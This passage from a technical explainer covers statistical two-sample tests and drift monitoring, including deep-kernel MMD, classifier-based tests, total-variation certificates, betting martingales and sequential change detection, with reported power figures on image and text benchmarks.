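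Training maximises an estimate of the test's power. If P ≠ Q and n is large, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal around the true value with a standard deviation of s/√n, where s depends on P, Q and the kernel. If the test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds r, its power is about

Φ(√n · MMD²/s − r/(√n · s)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As n grows, the first term comes to dominate, so the most powerful kernel is approximately the one with the largest ratio

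J = MMD²/s.

The ratio matters because the network could raise MMD² alone simply by choosing a kernel with more noise.

The procedure splits each sample in two. One part trains the network by gradient ascent on the estimated J. The other part supplies the statistic and the shuffles. As with any held-out test, the false-alarm guarantee holds however badly the training went. (The pseudocode in the preprint takes some training batches from the second part, which would break the guarantee, but its own comments and the surrounding text show that this is a misprint.)

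Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimated J approaches the true J uniformly over all networks with bounded weights, so with enough data the best kernel on the training part is close to the best kernel overall. The error is of order n^(−1/3), multiplied by a factor that includes the square root of the number of parameters. With 1,000 photographs and 200,000 parameters, n^(−1/3) is 0.1 and the square root is about 450, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that size. The result also assumes that training finds the maximum, and that the estimate of s contains a stabilising constant of n^(−1/3), whereas the published algorithm uses 10^(−8). The evidence for deep kernels at practical sample sizes is therefore experimental.

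In those experiments, the gain depended on the data. The first comparison below is between real handwritten digits and digits from a generative network. The second is between particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons and collisions that don't, using four measurements. Both kernels were trained to maximise J, and the Gaussian kernel's only trainable parameter was its width.

| Data | Sample size | Gaussian kernel, learned width | Deep kernel |
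|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 19% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 36% | 99.6% |
| Particle collisions | 1,000 | 13% | 11% |
| Particle collisions | 5,000 | 66% | 70% |

The network helped greatly with images but hardly at all when each data point was just four numbers. The training objective also mattered. Over four benchmarks, deep kernels trained to maximise J had an average power of 76%, compared with 60% for those whose features were trained with a classifier's loss.

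The main drawback is that data used for training can't be used for the test. For N points in total, the theory suggests training on a number of order (N√(log N))^(3/4), which is about 650 for N = 2,000, ignoring constants. Later work tries to recover some of the loss. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that deep-kernel tests had assumed equal sample sizes, although reference data are often plentiful, and reports higher power from using all of them. The benefit is limited because, when P = Q, the noise in the estimate is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. Compared with equal samples, an unlimited reference sample therefore halves the noise at best, about as much as doubling both samples would.

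*DUAL* (2025) combines the two approaches by learning several different kernels and aggregating them. It reports higher power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and a single deep kernel on clusters of points, handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) makes a change that takes less computation. It keeps the kernel unchanged and rescales MMD using the lengths of the two mean embeddings, and it reports higher average power than ordinary MMD with each of four kernels, including a deep one.

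### Tests in a learned embedding

A network already trained for another purpose can supply the features without using any of the test data. The user passes both samples through the network and runs an MMD test on the outputs. Any fixed network preserves the false-alarm guarantee, as long as neither sample was used to train it. This reduces the photographs from 3,072 coordinates to perhaps a few hundred, and according to Yan and Zhang's boundaries, the test can then detect subtler differences at the same sample size.

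With a characteristic kernel on a network's features, the test is consistent against shifts that change the distribution of those features, but it cannot detect other shifts. For example, if the network was trained to give a photograph and a darkened copy the same features, the test will miss a camera's gradual loss of brightness.

*AutoSciDACT* (2025) shows how effective a suitable embedding can be. Its contrastive encoder, a network that learns to place related inputs close together, embedded 8,500 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1. A kernel-based test on the embedded photographs separated the two collections by 2.2 standard deviations with the narrowest kernel and by more than ten with the wider ones, so choosing a good width is still important after embedding.

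Tian and colleagues train an encoder on the same data they test. They first pool all the photographs, remove the sample labels, and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each photograph and then reconstructs it. Reassigning photographs between the samples doesn't change this encoder, so it can be trained on all of them without making the test invalid. They then split the data, train a classifier or deep kernel on the encoder's features with one part, and run the permutation test on the other. Only this second stage reduces the data left for testing, by as much as training an ordinary deep kernel would.

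The first stage must not use the discarded sample labels, even indirectly. If the training program read all the reference photographs before the query photographs, the order would leak the labels into the encoder. The encoder must also be retrained for each new query batch, whereas a pretrained network can be reused for every batch. Tian and colleagues report higher power than earlier tests on Gaussian mixtures, handwritten digits and ImageNet. They argue against stopping after the first stage, because an encoder trained without the labels is not trained to emphasise the differences between the two samples.

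### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

The collectors of CIFAR-10.1 tried to select photographs the same way as for CIFAR-10, so the difference between the two datasets is subtle. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 photographs from each dataset and tested on another 1,031 from each. Their deep kernel rejected P = Q in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel of learned width.

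Recent tests do considerably better. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods with a new one adapted from generative models that learn to transport one distribution into another. The new method draws x from P and y from Q, picks a random point z on the line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction y − x from z. The training treats the two ends of the line symmetrically, so if P = Q the two directions are equally likely and there is nothing to predict. The test statistic is the average agreement between the network's output and the true direction on held-out pairs. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of each pair's contribution, so randomly flipping signs gives an exact threshold, as shuffling does.

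The table gives the power they report at α = 0.05. The last two columns compare real CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 images from each of two generators. MeanFlow produces an image in one step, and StyleGAN-XL is a network trained against a critic.

| Test | Data spent on learning | CIFAR-10.1 | MeanFlow images | StyleGAN-XL images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained to predict directions | Half | 99.8% | 35% | 23% |
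| Zero-flow, trained for power | Half | 99.5% | 60% | 36% |
| MMD-FUSE | None | 94% | 79% | 18% |
| MMDAgg | None | 86% | 75% | 22% |
| Deep kernel | Half | 83% | 28% | 15% |

No test performs best on every dataset. On MeanFlow images, the two methods that don't need to split the data outperform every learned method, perhaps because simple kernels can detect the difference and the extra test data help more than learning does. On StyleGAN-XL images, every test misses the difference most of the time.

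The CIFAR-10.1 percentages are less precise than they look. The collection has only about 2,000 photographs, so repeated trials reuse the same ones. In Liu and colleagues' design, each trial tested all 1,031 photographs left over from training. The percentages therefore describe results on these photographs more than on fresh draws from Q. Comparisons across papers are also risky. Wang and colleagues enlarged all images to 64 by 64 pixels, and nearly all the figures for new methods come from the people who proposed them.

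## Tests that train a classifier to tell the samples apart

Training a deep kernel on one part of the data and testing on the rest is a special case of an older idea, in which the user trains an ordinary classifier to tell query photographs from reference photographs. If the classifier does better than chance on photographs it has not seen, P and Q differ.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for two samples of equal size.

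1. Label every reference photograph 0 and every query photograph 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled photographs and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train any classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Count how many held-out photographs it labels correctly.
5. Reject P = Q if the count is higher than chance would explain.

If P = Q, a photograph contains no information about its label, which records the distribution it came from. If a fair coin decided the label of each of N held-out photographs, the classifier would predict each one correctly with probability ½, and the number of correct predictions would have a binomial distribution. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the test rejects if at least 527 predictions are correct. If the sample sizes are fixed in advance, the binomial threshold is only approximate, but shuffling the held-out labels gives an exact one.

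### The best possible accuracy

Let A be the set of photographs that a classifier labels as query photographs. With equal classes, its true accuracy is

a = ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)].

The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance, so a is at most ½ + TV/2. The classifier that reaches this limit labels a sample "query" exactly where the density q is higher than p. In the example where cats rise from 10% to 30%, it labels every cat "query" and every other photograph "reference". It correctly labels 30% of the query photographs and 90% of the reference photographs, so its accuracy is 60%, or (1 + 0.2)/2.

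Rearranging the inequality gives TV ≥ 2a − 1 for every classifier. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both facts to compare road tests of self-driving cars in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. A badly trained classifier can miss a shift because its accuracy stays near ½. When P = Q, no classifier has a true accuracy above ½, so bad training cannot produce a false shift.

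### A certificate for the size of the shift

Two real samples rarely come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data a good test will nearly always reject. Michel and Näf (2020) therefore argue in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* that a rejection should come with a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions.

Held-out accuracy provides one. Suppose the classifier labels 600 of the 1,000 coin-flip photographs correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20/2,000) = 0.039. With 95% confidence, therefore, a ≥ 0.561 and

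TV ≥ 2 × 0.561 − 1 ≈ 0.12.

At least 12% of the probability in P would have to change to turn it into Q. An exact binomial calculation raises this lower bound from 0.12 to about 0.15. If the samples differ in size, the user computes the accuracy on each, adds the two and subtracts 1 to estimate 2a − 1. With 5,000 reference photographs, 500 query photographs and 60% accuracy on both, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.14.

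The certificate is valid for any P and Q, any classifier and any number of dimensions. It requires held-out photographs that are independent of each other and were not used to train or choose the classifier. A user who tries 20 classifiers on the same held-out photographs and reports the best has to divide the 5% among all 20, which lowers the bound in the original example from 0.12 to 0.09.

The classifier's accuracy gives no similar guarantee that a shift is small. If the classifier gets 500 of the 1,000 right, its true accuracy is below 54% with 95% confidence, but another classifier might do far better, so the total variation distance could still be anything up to 1. The distance is 1 for the replayed archive of a billion photographs, even though a network trained on a few thousand of them would perform at chance on the rest.

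### How much data the test needs

Let the true accuracy be ½ + ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power by

Φ((ε√N − z/2)/√(¼ − ε²)),

where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. For 95% power, the test needs about 265 held-out photographs if the true accuracy is 60%, and about 3,000 if it is 53%. A more flexible classifier may reach a higher accuracy, but it usually needs more training data, and this leaves fewer photographs for the test.

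Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) prove in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* that the test is consistent for any classifier whose true accuracy converges to a value above ½, however fast the dimension grows relative to the sample size. The result holds whether the threshold comes from a normal approximation or from permutations, and 20 permutations are enough at α = 0.05. The condition is strong, though, because the user doesn't know whether a particular network will do better than chance on a particular pair of distributions.

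For a finer comparison, Kim and colleagues turn to two Gaussians with different means and the same known covariance. The classical method here is Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the sample means relative to the spread of the data. They compare it with the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer mean on the same scale. Let ρ be the length of the shift in standard deviations, and let n and d grow in proportion while the shift shrinks. With n points per sample and half of them held out, the powers approach

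- Φ(nρ²/√(8d) − z) for Hotelling's test,
- Φ(nρ²/√(8πd) − z) for the classifier.

The classifier test therefore needs √π (about 1.77) times as much data for the same power. For 200 points per sample in 200 dimensions, with every mean shifted by 0.04 standard deviations, these formulas give a power of 48% for Hotelling's test and 23% for the classifier test. The best possible accuracy against this shift is 61%, but after training on 100 points from each sample, the classifier reaches only about 53%.

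In the general formula from Kim and colleagues, a factor of √2 in the loss comes from splitting the data in half, which is the best division for samples of equal size. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from reducing each prediction to right or wrong. This second loss is smaller when the data have heavier tails than a Gaussian, because outlying points add less noise to a count than to an average.

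A test can detect a shift even when its classifier predicts barely better than chance. Suppose the data take 10,000 equally common values under P, and under Q half of these values are 10% more common and half are 10% less common. The best possible accuracy is 52.5%. A simple classifier assigns each value to whichever sample contained it more often in training. With 100,000 training points from each distribution, its accuracy is about 50.4%. On another 100,000 held-out points from each distribution, that accuracy is about four standard errors above chance.

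Gerber (2024), in *Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing and Applications of the Energy Distance*, proves that tests of this family are nearly optimal in the amount of data they need for discrete distributions, smooth densities and Gaussians. This is consistent with Gerber and colleagues' finding that searching for the hyperplane that best separates the samples can need far more data than the best rate, since that search allows only one kind of classifier. The result doesn't show that any given neural network is near-optimal, because a classifier that always answers "reference" has no power.

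### What accuracy leaves out

A test that counts correct answers treats a photograph with a predicted probability of 0.51 of coming from the query sample the same as one with 0.99. Michel and Näf show how much this can matter with an example in which P is a 12-dimensional Gaussian and Q is the same distribution with 1% of it replaced by a cluster centred elsewhere. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, estimates the probability that each point comes from Q. The table shows how many of 10,000 new points from each distribution the forest assigns to Q.

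| Cutoff on the predicted probability | Points from P | Points from Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0009 |

The second p-value is probably the smallest that the number of shuffles allowed, because chance would produce a split as uneven as 13 to 75 far less often than once in a million trials. With a cutoff of 0.5, thousands of uninformative points obscure the few dozen informative ones.

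The best cutoff depends on the shift, so the user can't know it in advance. Michel and Näf construct a lower bound on the total variation distance that takes every cutoff into account. They prove that, as the sample size grows, this bound can detect shifts that shrink as fast as those the best cutoff could detect. Their bound with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 achieves this only when 0.5 is the best cutoff.

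Another remedy is to use the predicted probabilities themselves. With equal classes, a perfect classifier gives the probability

h(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

so the odds h/(1 − h) equal the density ratio q/p. The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, is what the likelihood-ratio test adds up, and that test is the most powerful one when P and Q are known. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, build their statistic from estimated probabilities for this reason. A test on logits compares the average logit in the two held-out samples. Near h = ½ the logit is approximately 4(h − ½), so for small shifts averaging logits and averaging probabilities give nearly the same test. For large ones, a few confident mistakes can dominate an average of logits, whereas probabilities are bounded.

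Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, average the output of a learned function h, which they call a witness. The statistic is the difference between its averages on the two held-out samples. With N held-out points, half from each sample, the power is about Φ(√N · R − z), where

R = |E h(x) − E h(y)| / √(2 Var h(x) + 2 Var h(y)), with x drawn from P and y from Q.

The best witness is therefore the one with the largest R. Few programs can maximise R directly, but Kübler and colleagues prove that minimising squared error finds the same witness. Shifting and rescaling a given h to predict the 0 and 1 labels as well as possible gives an average squared error of 1/(4(1 + R²)). The function with the smallest error is the probability q/(p + q) above, which also minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Any software for regression or classification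 can therefore train the test, including AutoML programs, which choose and tune a model automatically.

### The same test written with a kernel

A witness test is an MMD test with a learned kernel. Take k(x, y) = h(x)h(y), which describes each photograph by the single feature h. The mean embeddings are then the average values of h under P and Q, and

MMD = |E h(x) − E h(y)|.

If h is 1 for photographs that the classifier labels as query and 0 for the rest, the MMD is |Q(A) − P(A)|, where A is the set of photographs labelled as query. This equals |2a − 1|, where a is the classifier's accuracy, so an accuracy of 60% gives an MMD of 0.2.

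This kernel is not characteristic, because it cannot detect a difference that leaves the average of h unchanged. A deep kernel keeps many more features, which might reveal something that the network missed in training. Kübler and colleagues show that the extra features don't help with unlimited data, because the best kernel has the one-feature form with h = q/(p + q). It is less clear whether they help with limited data. A witness test did best on both the nine clusters of points and the particle collisions, which Liu and colleagues had used to show the advantages of deep kernels. But the winning witness on the collisions was itself built with kernels, so the result supports learning one function rather than a whole kernel, and is little evidence of how kernels compare with other models.

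### Avoiding the split

Half the data are used for training, and none of the remedies above make that half available for the test. Retraining on all the photographs after every shuffle of the labels avoids the split. But if the statistic is accuracy, this can fail in high dimension, because the classifier may reach 100% accuracy on every shuffle.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, also retrain the classifier after each shuffle of the labels, but use a different test statistic. They train a linear classifier, project all the points onto the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and measure the distance between the two samples' projected means. For two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the projections look well separated. They look just as well separated after shuffling and retraining,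 so the test does not reject.

The choice of measure affects which shifts this test can detect. Wei and colleagues compared a Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean, projecting the samples onto the line through the two sample means. They detected the difference when they divided the distance between the projected means by its standard error, but not when they used the distance alone. Without the division, the statistic is the distance between the sample means, which is the biased MMD for the kernel ⟨x, y⟩.

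Simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that avoiding the split doesn't always increase power. With 200 points per sample in 200 dimensions, accuracy on held-out points gave slightly higher power than accuracy on the training points with retraining. The opposite tended to hold in lower dimensions or with smaller samples. Kübler and colleagues mention a third option, which is to train a witness on each half of the data and apply it to the other half. Every point then contributes to the statistic, but the scores become dependent, and the paper leaves open how to obtain reliable p-values.

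### Kernel tests and classifier tests compared

Kübler and colleagues ran both families of tests on Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark, which applies 33 kinds of shift to MNIST digits and 33 to CIFAR-10 photographs. Some shifts added noise, rotated the images or removed a class, and many affected only part of the query sample. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each test detected at α = 0.05. The sample size is the number of images in each sample before splitting.

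| Test | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDAgg, no split | 28 | 40 | 43 | 52 | 58 | 79 |
| Deep kernel | 19 | 25 | 36 | 48 | 56 | 65 |
| AutoML witness | 24 | 37 | 46 | 62 | 67 | 87 |
| AutoML classifier, probabilities | 19 | 38 | 46 | 61 | 67 | 87 |
| Same classifier, accuracy only | 14 | 31 | 43 | 51 | 59 | 86 |
| Classifier with a fixed network, accuracy only | 3 | 11 | 21 | 42 | 51 | 67 |

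Each figure is based on 330 tests, so differences of two or three points may be chance. MMDAgg is ahead up to 50 images, where giving up half the data reduces power most. The witness test is clearly better from 500 images. Using the classifier's probabilities gives more power than using its accuracy at every sample size, but the gap shrinks from ten points at 500 images to almost nothing at 10,000. The choice of model matters at least as much. At 100 images, replacing the fixed network with an automatically chosen classifier doubles the power of the accuracy test.

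This evidence covers only these particular shifts. A simpler method detected 65% of them with 500 images and 70% with 1,000, slightly more than the witness. It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability from a network already trained to recognise the images.

Classifier tests also generally outperformed MMD tests in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments. At α = 0.01, they tested whether machine-learning articles on Bayesian inference differ from those on deep learning, holding out 216 articles. A small neural network detected the difference every time, while the all-pairs MMD test detected it 91% of the time and the linear-time version 26%. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the all-pairs MMD test had a power of 100% and the network 99.7%. Their simulated examples included only the linear-time MMD test, so those results overstate the advantage of classifiers.

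**Dimension.** In high dimension, a test with a fixed kernel detects little beyond means and total variance unless the samples are large. A classifier doesn't have this built-in limit, but it has to learn the difference in training. In the image made up of pixel triples, on which the Gaussian kernel lost all its power, a classifier that checked whether one triple had an even or odd number of black pixels would be right every time. But an image with 3,072 pixels contains almost five billion triples, and no single pixel or pair of pixels helps identify which triples to check.

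Kernel tests do well when the difference is spread over much of the data at about the scale of the kernel's width. The MeanFlow images, on which the unsplit kernel tests beat every learned one, may be such a case. Classifiers do better when the difference is a pattern that barely affects the raw distances between points, or when it affects few points. In the example with 1% contamination, the MMD is at most 0.014 for any kernel with values between 0 and 1, yet the random forest with the higher cutoff detected the cluster easily.

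When only the class proportions change, kernel and classifier tests need similar numbers of photographs. If cats rise from 10% to 30%, the MMD test on predicted classes needs about 300 photographs in total for 95% power. The best classifier needs about 170 held-out photographs with a permutation threshold, so the classifier test needs fewer in total only if it can learn the rule from fewer than 130 training photographs.

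Kim and colleagues recommend a test designed for a specific difference when data are scarce and the user can say what difference to expect. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured, as images are, and the difference is hard to describe in advance.

**Computing time.** The time a full kernel test takes grows with the square of the sample size. A classifier test usually takes most of its time in training. After that, it evaluates h once for each held-out point, and each shuffle only rearranges those numbers. Kübler and colleagues gave the AutoML program five minutes for each test by default. A kernel test is therefore faster for a few hundred points, but this advantage shrinks as the samples grow.

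### Finding the points that differ

To see what changed, a user can sort the held-out photographs by predicted probability. Those with the highest values are most typical of the query sample. Sorting by the kernel witness function serves the same purpose, but with many classifiers the user can also see which features influenced the predictions. In the experiment with facial expressions, the network's weights were largest around the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a Gaussian with a Student's t distribution of the same mean and variance, the predicted probabilities showed that the two differed most at their peaks.

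A high score for one photograph is weak evidence, because some photographs will score highly even when P = Q. Lu and colleagues average the predicted probability over each point's nearest neighbours and look for neighbourhoods where the average differs significantly from ½, correcting for the number of neighbourhoods tested. On simulated data, their classifier was 53.1% accurate when the difference was confined to one region and 64.9% accurate when it was widespread. The p-values were the same in both cases (0.012 for the classifier and 0.016 for MMD), whereas the accuracies correspond to total variation distances of at least about 0.06 and 0.30, before allowing for sampling error.

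A classifier may find a difference that the user does not care about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to rank image generators by how hard their output was to tell from real photographs. On raw pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. They then ran the tests on features from a network trained on natural photographs, and different generators got different scores. They had no objective measure of image quality to check this ranking against.

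## Monitoring a data stream with repeated tests

A deployed classifier receives new photographs every day, so its operator will want to test more than one batch. If the distribution stays the same and the operator runs an independent test at level 0.05 each day, the probability of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 0.79. Comparing every batch with the same reference sample makes the results dependent, and false alarms tend to come in runs because an unrepresentative reference sample affects every test.

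The operator could divide α among the days. For thirty days, each test would run at level 0.05/30, and a permutation test would need at least 599 shuffles before it could reject. With no end date, the test on day t could run at level α/(t(t + 1)), since these levels add up to α over all days. By day 365 this level is about 0.0000004, which requires 2.7 million shuffles. Each test also uses only one day's batch, so evidence for a slight but lasting shift never accumulates.

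Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far also raises too many false alarms. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that finds no significant effect with 100 participants and tests again with 200. The second test is not valid at its stated level, because the researchers ran it only after the first found no significant effect.

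### Betting against the null hypothesis

Testing by betting replaces the separate tests with one running total. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth W₀ = 1 and bets against P = Q at every step:

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t g_t(z_t)).

Here z_t is the new data, g_t is a payoff function that is never below −1 and has mean zero if P = Q, and λ_t is the fraction of the wealth that is bet, between 0 and 1. The bettor can use all earlier data to choose g_t and λ_t, but must fix both before seeing z_t. The test rejects P = Q when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

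By Ville's inequality, if P = Q, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 1/α. Fair bets don't change the expected wealth, so it is still 1 at any later time. Let p be the probability that the bettor has stopped by then. Wealth is never negative, so the expected wealth is at least p/α, and therefore p ≤ α. The operator can check the wealth after every photograph and stop at any time, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds for every P.

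If data collection has to end before the wealth reaches 1/α, the operator can draw one number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and reject if the final wealth is at least U/α. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, note that this increases power and keeps the test valid. At α = 0.05, a final wealth of 8 would lead to rejection 40% of the time.

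Suppose a fair coin decides whether each photograph comes from the reference or the query distribution, and a classifier guesses which. The payoff is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. If the classifier is right 60% of the time and the bettor stakes 20% of the wealth, the average growth of log wealth is

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201

per photograph. Since log 20 is 3.00, the wealth reaches 20 after about 149 photographs at this rate. The actual number varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 120. It takes about 400 photographs for the test to have 95% power, compared with 265 for an accuracy test whose sample size is fixed in advance. The betting test usually stops much sooner than that, and nobody has to guess the right sample size.

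A stake of 20% gives the fastest growth for this classifier. With a stake of 10%, the wealth would take about 199 photographs to reach 20. With 40%, it would shrink in the long run, even though most guesses are right.

### Payoffs from kernels and classifiers

In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) describe a test that takes one reference photograph x and one query photograph y at each step. The payoff is f(x) − f(y), where f is an estimate of the MMD witness function learned from earlier pairs. If P = Q, then f(x) and f(y) have the same distribution, so the payoff has mean zero however poor the estimate is.

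For example, suppose the earlier reference points are 0 and 1, the earlier query points are 2 and 3, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. The estimated witness function, scaled to keep payoffs between −1 and 1, gives a payoff of 0.65 for the new pair x = 0.5 and y = 2.5. With λ = 0.5, the wealth rises by 32%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas bet on a model's predictions of which distribution each new point came from. The model predicts first and trains on the point afterwards, so every point is used for both testing and training without splitting the data. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, likewise train a classifier online and score it on each new input before updating it. Early bets do no better than chance because the classifier has learned little, and the example with 60% accuracy leaves out this early period.

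### How much to bet

A standard rule sets λ to the value that would have earned the most on the bets so far. Xu and colleagues point out that the early payoffs are outdated, because they came from witness functions estimated from very few pairs. Their method leaves out each past pair in turn, estimates the witness function from all the others, and computes its payoff on the pair left out. It then chooses the λ that maximises the average log growth over these payoffs. The method uses only past data to choose λ, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

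A second version also limits the bets while the estimated MMD is uncertain. In theory, this limit requires a margin of error on a variance estimate, but Xu and colleagues omit this margin in practice because the available bounds are too loose. The omission affects only how well the bets perform, because any λ chosen from past data is valid.

They ran each test 1,000 times at level 0.05 on four main problems:

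- a uniform distribution on a square against one with ripples;
- a round Gaussian against an X-shaped mixture;
- CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, using 100 features from a pretrained network;
- simulated activity of ten of a rat's brain cells in two boxes, one with an extra wall.

The version with limited bets matched or beat the other betting rules almost everywhere, and its power was more than five points higher on some problems. Limiting the bets raised power by almost ten points on the X-shaped mixture. Much of the gain over Shekhar and Ramdas's test came from estimating the witness function directly from all earlier pairs, which gave significantly higher power with every betting rule Xu and colleagues combined it with. Shekhar and Ramdas's test instead adjusts the function by small gradient steps, which come with guarantees even if an adversary picks the data.

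These results give the power after a given number of pairs, which is the probability that the test has detected the difference by then. The false-alarm rate is at most 5% by Ville's inequality. The kernel widths came from a validation set that contained the shift. A real monitor would not have such a set, but the bettor can also use past data to choose a new width before each bet. In these experiments, P and Q also differ from the first pair onwards. If a change occurs midway, the pairs before and after it follow different distributions, so past pairs are a less accurate guide to the next one.

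### Lifetime false alarms and the time between them

In monitoring, the change usually comes midway through the stream, and a single bettor who starts on the first day is slow to detect it. In the example with 20% stakes, log wealth falls by about 0.0204 per photograph while P = Q, so typical wealth after 1,000 photographs is about one billionth. If the change occurs then, the bettor needs about 1,160 more photographs to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 149 for a bettor who starts when the change occurs.

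The remedy is to start a new bettor at every step. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives an algorithm for doing this under either of two guarantees. The algorithm multiplies the wealth of the bettor who starts at step k by a weight w_k, and raises an alarm when the sum or the maximum of the weighted wealths reaches a threshold.

For a **lifetime bound**, the weights add up to at most 1 and the threshold is 1/α, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

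The **average run length** is the expected time to the first false alarm. It is at least γ if the alarm threshold is γ and no weight exceeds 1. When P = Q, the expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of units invested, and at most one unit is invested per step. The total wealth at the alarm is at least γ, so the expected number of steps is also at least γ.

The table compares detection delays, measured as the number of photographs between the change and the alarm. Each delay is the required log growth divided by the average growth per photograph with the 60% classifier. Where there are new bettors, the calculation counts only the one who starts at the change. The lifetime bounds use α = 0.05, and the weights in the third column are 1/(k(k + 1)).

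| Photographs before the change | One bettor, lifetime bound | New bettors, lifetime bound | New bettors, average run length 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 180 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,160 | 840 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,520 | 460 |

The delay in the last column doesn't depend on when the change occurs, but this monitor could raise around 100 false alarms in a million photographs if the operator restarted it after each one. If false alarms come at a steady rate, an average run length of 10,000 means a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 photographs. The average alone doesn't rule out very early alarms, because a monitor that raised an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waited 20,000 photographs would satisfy the same guarantee.

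A lifetime bound suits a short trial, or a deployment where one alarm has serious consequences, such as the withdrawal of a medical product. Average run length is a better fit for a service that runs for years and has staff who can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor.

The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which is older than the betting approach, also controls average run length. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) describes a version that compares two new points with two reference points using the linear-time estimate of MMD², subtracts a constant δ, and adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. Before a change the total tends to fall, and afterwards it tends to rise if MMD² is greater than δ.

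Flynn and Yoo prove that the average run length grows at least exponentially with h, while the worst-case expected delay grows at most linearly. Their constants are loose. With MMD² = 1/6, δ = 1/32 and a kernel bounded by 0.5, a guaranteed run length of 10,000 gives a delay bound of about 16,000, so a false alarm could be expected before the detection. In practice, the method can be much faster than this bound. In one simulated stream whose variance rose from 1 to 4 at observation 200, it raised an alarm at observation 225. The classical CUSUM, which requires both distributions to be known, raised one at 212.

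### Monitoring one stream against a small reference sample

The kernel methods above take new reference data at every step, so monitoring a million photographs would require about a million reference photographs. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use one small reference sample throughout. Their payoff for a new observation x is

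f_t(x) − the average of f_t over the m reference points.

A new bettor starts at every step, and the monitor tracks the bettors' total wealth with the update M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ × payoff). It raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. To choose f_t, it estimates the most likely change point in the past stream, then trains a logistic regression to distinguish the observations before that point from those after it.

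Some of their monitors use a pretrained network's embeddings of the texts or images. Another uses a language model to list key phrases for each past observation, then groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and the answers become the classifier's inputs. An ensemble averages the wealth of this monitor and the embedding monitor.

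Zhou and colleagues compared these with monitors that used a fixed score, in streams with m = 30.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
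| AI-drafted clinical notes and doctors' edits | Software update | Ensemble and embeddings |

The adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than the fixed ones at the same target run length. On the reviews, even a fixed monitor that measured similarity to a written description of the change was slow, which suggests that directions in embedding space are hard to describe in words. The software update made the draft notes more concise, and many doctors said it had improved them, so the monitors correctly detected a shift that wasn't harmful.

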